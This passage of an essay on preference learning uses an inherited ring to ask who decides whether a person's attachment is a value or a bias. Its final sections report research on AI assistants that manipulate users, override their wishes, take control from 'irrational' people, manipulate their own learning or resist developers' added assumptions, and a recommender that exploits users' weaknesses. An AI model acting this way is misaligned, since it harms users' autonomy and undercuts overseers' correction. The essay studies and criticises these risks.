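Ana's answer may also depend on when she is asked. A month after the funeral she may refuse any offer, and thirty years later she may hardly remember which ring is which. An assistant could try to serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when a preference changes because a person has learned something. When it changes without the person learning anything, neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed, and an assistant needs another reason to favor one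 of them. They also doubt that an assistant could add up the preferences of past, present and future selves, because someone would have to decide how much weight to give each self.

If Ana chooses the assumptions, she will most likely keep the ring. But she could also treat her preference for it as a bias and tell her assistant to ignore her whenever she gets sentimental about jewelry. An assistant that followed this instruction would trade the ring away over her protests.

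### Experts on judgment

Experts have strengths that ordinary people lack. Researchers discovered many cognitive biases only recently, which suggests that ordinary people aren't good at intuitively recognizing their own errors. An expert can also apply one standard to thousands of people and has no sentimental attachment to this ring.

Expertise in how people choose doesn't include expertise in what is worth choosing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts to filter or correct preferences before relying on them. Some economists leave out choices that people make under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. Others propose "laundered" preferences, corrected for biases. Whoever uses these methods must decide which conditions distort a choice and how much information is enough, and they can't get either answer from the theory of preferences.

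Conclusions about what Ana values depend heavily on who decides how to interpret her grief. An economist might treat it like addiction and discard the choices she made in the months after her grandmother died. Someone else might think she saw most clearly in those months what the ring meant to her. A psychologist can measure how grief changes her price for the ring, but can't tell from those measurements which price to trust.

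Of the candidates, experts are probably the most likely to rule against Ana. They are trained to look for departures from a standard, and several who study originals already use words like "magical" and "bias". A careful expert would add that no experiment has shown her to be wrong. The Allais paradox is a reason for caution, because it involves only money and stated odds, yet thoughtful people still disagree about what is rational.

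### A public process

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should act as a good assistant would. They think developers already do something like this, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether they are helpful or harmless, not whether the raters personally want them.

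In their account, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what someone wants or carry conclusions from one part of her life into another without good reason. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It also respects the values behind her requests and lets those values change without manipulating them.

A standard for conduct gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it can settle what the assistant does without settling what Ana wants. A house sitter doesn't need a theory of the owner's psychology to know not to trade away her jewelry. Members of the public who disagree about whether attachments to originals are rational might still agree that an assistant shouldn't sell a keepsake without permission.

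The rule leaves gaps, though. The assistant has to recognize a keepsake, so its designer must already have had it record provenance. A good assistant also gives a person's deeper values priority over some of her immediate requests, so it has to decide which is which. If Ana is unconscious in a hospital and the bills are due, it may have to decide about the ring without her.

When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow the standards people would agree to if they bargained. But to work out what those standards would be, the system has to model what each person wants, which brings back the original problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other answer suits Ana better. Where a system's actions barely affect anyone else, people can each use one that follows their own goals, and disagreement does little harm. Kelly's assistant can swap his father's watch while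 Ana's keeps the ring. This stops working if Ana's sister expects to inherit the ring, because swapping it would affect her too.

A simple majority vote could also be unfair. If most people think heirlooms are clutter, it could impose that view on those who don't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that some decisions should give extra weight, or even a veto, to the people who stand to lose most. Ana has the most to lose over the ring, so a public process with this safeguard would return much of the decision to her.

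Edelman and colleagues think that better agreements need richer descriptions of what people value. A ranking records that Ana prefers the ring, but not why. A written principle such as "be helpful" gives a reason but leaves its application unclear. If a user asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot told to be helpful could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Edelman and colleagues instead propose *thick models of value*, which record how a value connects to other values and to the choices it should guide, and which exclude signals such as addictions and passing fads.

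Their main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection they cared about things like whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether a person grows wiser by moving from one such value to another, and an algorithm uses these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

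That is encouraging evidence about fairness, but a fair process can still produce a wrong answer, and people sampled in India might reach other conclusions about originals. Suppose the interviewer asks about Ana. People who want her to take the cash and people who want her to refuse may both say that what matters is whether she can still feel close to her grandmother. They would then agree on the value but disagree about whether the copy serves it as well as the ring does.

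The exclusions are also risky for people with less respectable attachments. Edelman and colleagues want to separate what most people would recognize as legitimate values, such as love and community, from other signals, including tastes. Ana's attachment to her ring would probably count as love of family, but if a man simply likes owning a real moon rock, his preference might not count as a value. It should count, because a taste can be part of what someone wants.

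Edelman and colleagues could reply that every method excludes something, but theirs lets people inspect and challenge what it excludes. This depends on people being able to use the method, and they acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### The AI system

An AI system could draw on more psychology than any one expert knows and spend more time on Ana than any public assembly would. It could also adapt its assumptions to each person. Horter and colleagues' method already uses a language model to judge which choices look biased.

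More intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because even perfect predictions of Ana's behavior can't separate what she wants from her errors. An AI that does separate them must be using assumptions, which most likely come from the text it learned from or the company that trained it. Letting the AI choose the assumptions therefore often means letting the public or the developer choose them, without finding out what they chose.

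Edelman and colleagues also warn that in long conversations, a model that suggests a preference may treat the user's agreement as evidence of what she wanted. They add that an assistant looking for her "true" values without principled limits may project arbitrary interpretations onto her behavior.

The assistant's decision about Ana would depend heavily on its instructions. If it follows the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, it will probably keep the ring or ask her. If its instructions are to increase her wealth, it has a strong reason to swap the ring.

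### An offer of ten units

An offer may arrive before any of these candidates has chosen the assumptions. Suppose someone offers Ana's assistant the copy plus 10 units for the ring, and the assistant has to decide for her. The swap gains her 10 units if her preference for the original is a bias, but loses her 50 if it is a value, because the ring is then worth 60 units more to her than the copy.

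Let *q* be the probability of the value reading. The expected gain from swapping is

10(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 10 − 60*q*

This is above zero only if *q* is below one sixth, so the assistant must be more than five-sixths sure that Ana is making a mistake to justify the swap. For an offer of *c* units, the same calculation gives *c* − 60*q*, so the swap is justified only when *c* is more than 60*q*.

| Probability of the value reading | Expected gain from the copy + 10 | Swapping pays above |
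|---|---|---|
| 90% | −44 | 54 |
| 50% | −20 | 30 |
| One sixth | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | +4 | 6 |
| 2% | +8.8 | 1.2 |

We can't learn *q* from Ana's behavior, but we can calculate when it matters who chooses it. At 10 units, the candidates for choosing it can disagree widely about *q* and still all refuse the swap, as long as none of them is nearly certain that Ana is in error. At 50 units, the threshold for *q* rises to five sixths, so anyone who gives the bias reading more than one chance in six should accept. An assistant with no agreed assumptions therefore has a reasonable case for refusing low offers, but whether it should refuse high ones depends on whose estimate of *q* it uses.

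The calculation leaves out stranger accounts of Ana, such as one where she hates the ring. It also gives a unit lost the same weight as a unit gained. Someone who thinks taking a person's heirloom is worse than failing to earn her some cash will want *q* to be even lower before the assistant swaps.

### Waiting and asking

The assistant has a reason to wait even when *q* is below one sixth, because a swap may be final and a similar offer often comes later. Suppose someone will eventually determine which reading is right, and the chance of a similar offer after that is *r*. The expected gain from waiting is 10*r*(1 − *q*), because the assistant will swap later only if the bias reading proves correct. Waiting is better when *q* is above (1 − *r*)/(6 − *r*). The threshold for swapping now therefore falls from one sixth to one eleventh if there is an even chance of another offer, and to about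 2% if the chance is 90%.

The argument for waiting depends on the question having an answer that somebody will find. It is also weaker if the ring won't last. If Ana's house is about to flood, the copy and 10 units may be all she can still get. An urgent need for money to buy medicine could weaken the argument too, since a later offer would come too late.

A right to undo the trade doesn't help the assistant find out which reading is correct. Suppose the dealer will return the ring within a week in exchange for the copy, the 10 units and a fee of 5. If the assistant tells Ana about the swap, she will pay the fee to get her ring back, whether she values the original or is making an error. Either way she is 5 units worse off than if the assistant had refused the trade. If it doesn't tell her, she won't use the right.

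The remaining option is to ask Ana first. A real assistant doesn't know her whole policy, so it may learn something from her answer. She might say that she never got on with her grandmother and would be glad of the money. Asking also lets Ana make the decision, which matters even if the assistant already knows what she will say.

Asking Ana isn't neutral between the two readings, because she refuses and keeps the ring. If the bias reading is right, she misses 10 units that an assistant acting on that reading would have earned her. A designer who makes the assistant ask has decided that Ana's authority over the ring is worth that risk. I think this is a good decision for a grandmother's ring but a poor one for everything in the house, since an assistant that asks about every object doesn't save her much work.

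What the assistant asks also matters. If it asks "Will you take the copy and 10 units?", her answer settles only one trade. Asking "When you refuse offers like this, should I treat it as a mistake?" would settle many, but she would have to judge her own rationality, and the wording and order of questions can distort that kind of judgment most.

### Changing Ana to fit the model

An assistant that can influence Ana can also end the mismatch between its model and her behavior by changing her behavior. In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that *override* a person's reward function, with examples ranging from manipulative ads to drug injections and coercive brain surgery. Even a simple advertising system might show people a manipulative ad, then infer from their purchases that they really like the product.

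Suppose Ana's assistant believes that provenance doesn't matter and spends a month persuading her of this. Afterward she accepts the copy for 10 units. Her behavior can't show whether she has stopped wanting the original or still wants it but no longer insists on it. The same is true if she is trained to compare rings by material and workmanship.

Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to define when an action overrides Ana's reward function: it does so if it puts her in a situation where following her own policy makes her lose a lot of reward. If the value reading was right before the persuasion, she loses 50 units by accepting the 10, so the persuasion overrode her. On the bias reading, she gains 10 units if she is persuaded and loses out if she is left alone. The definition has no neutral starting point, so failing to make someone more rational can also count as overriding her. Armstrong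 and Mindermann acknowledge that it doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which most people would want it to protect.

They also show why a system might choose to override someone even if it thinks her new wants are probably not genuine. On the value reading, Ana gets 100 units of reward from keeping the ring. Suppose the assistant can make her ecstatic about keeping it, which would be worth 200, the most the model allows, if her new wants are genuine. The assistant thinks there is only a 1% chance that they are. If they aren't, she still has the ring and still gets 100. The expected reward from persuading her is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 100, or 101, which is more than the 100 she gets if the assistant leaves her alone, and persuading her would come out ahead at any chance above zero.

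If the assistant thinks Ana is irrational, it has a more direct motive, because it could improve on her mistaken choices. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot serving an irrational person shouldn't obey her blindly. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the darker conclusion that the robot that served her best "would take control away from an irrational human".

The danger can begin while the developer is still adjusting the assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong point out that a system that pursues its goals while it is still learning them can have an incentive to manipulate the learning. It may also try to stop its developers from adding further assumptions. Ana's assistant could mildly manipulate what it learns by asking about metal and workmanship before it asks about her grandmother. Methods for removing such incentives exist, but they are hard to put into practice.

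Gorman and Armstrong used a simulation to examine how a system uses knowledge of people's weaknesses. Each day a recommender chose one of 1,000 videos for a user, and its only goal was to get the user to watch to the end. Five features of each video appealed to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, exploited irrationalities. They averaged the results over 150 simulated users and measured the benefit to the user against spending the time on something else, which scored zero.

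| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and irrationalities, wants views | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Picks the video the user would most prefer | About 46% | About +3 |

Among the systems built to maximize views, the one initially given only the user's preferences did the least harm, though it did more harm as it learned to exploit the user. The one initially given only the user's irrationalities did the most harm at first. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer to teach a system what people value than to teach it their biases and let it deduce their values.

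Their advice is hard to apply to Ana, because they had decided in advance which features were preferences and which were irrationalities. Someone who wants to exploit her needs to know only the total of 60 units. A dealer who gets hold of the ring can charge her up to 60 to return it, whether her preference for the original is a value or a bias. She gets back something worth the price if it is a value, but gets nothing for her money if it is a bias.

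One possible safeguard is to judge any persuasion by what Ana wanted before it began. This works if the assistant treats her preference for the original ring as a value, because it can see that talking her into the swap would leave her 50 units worse off. But if it treats the preference as a bias, it would still conclude that it should talk her into the swap. A standard for the assistant's role could do better, since it can forbid talking her into the swap without deciding what the ring is worth to her. The assistant could tell Ana what a jeweler would pay for each ring, but it would have to leave her feelings about her grandmother alone.
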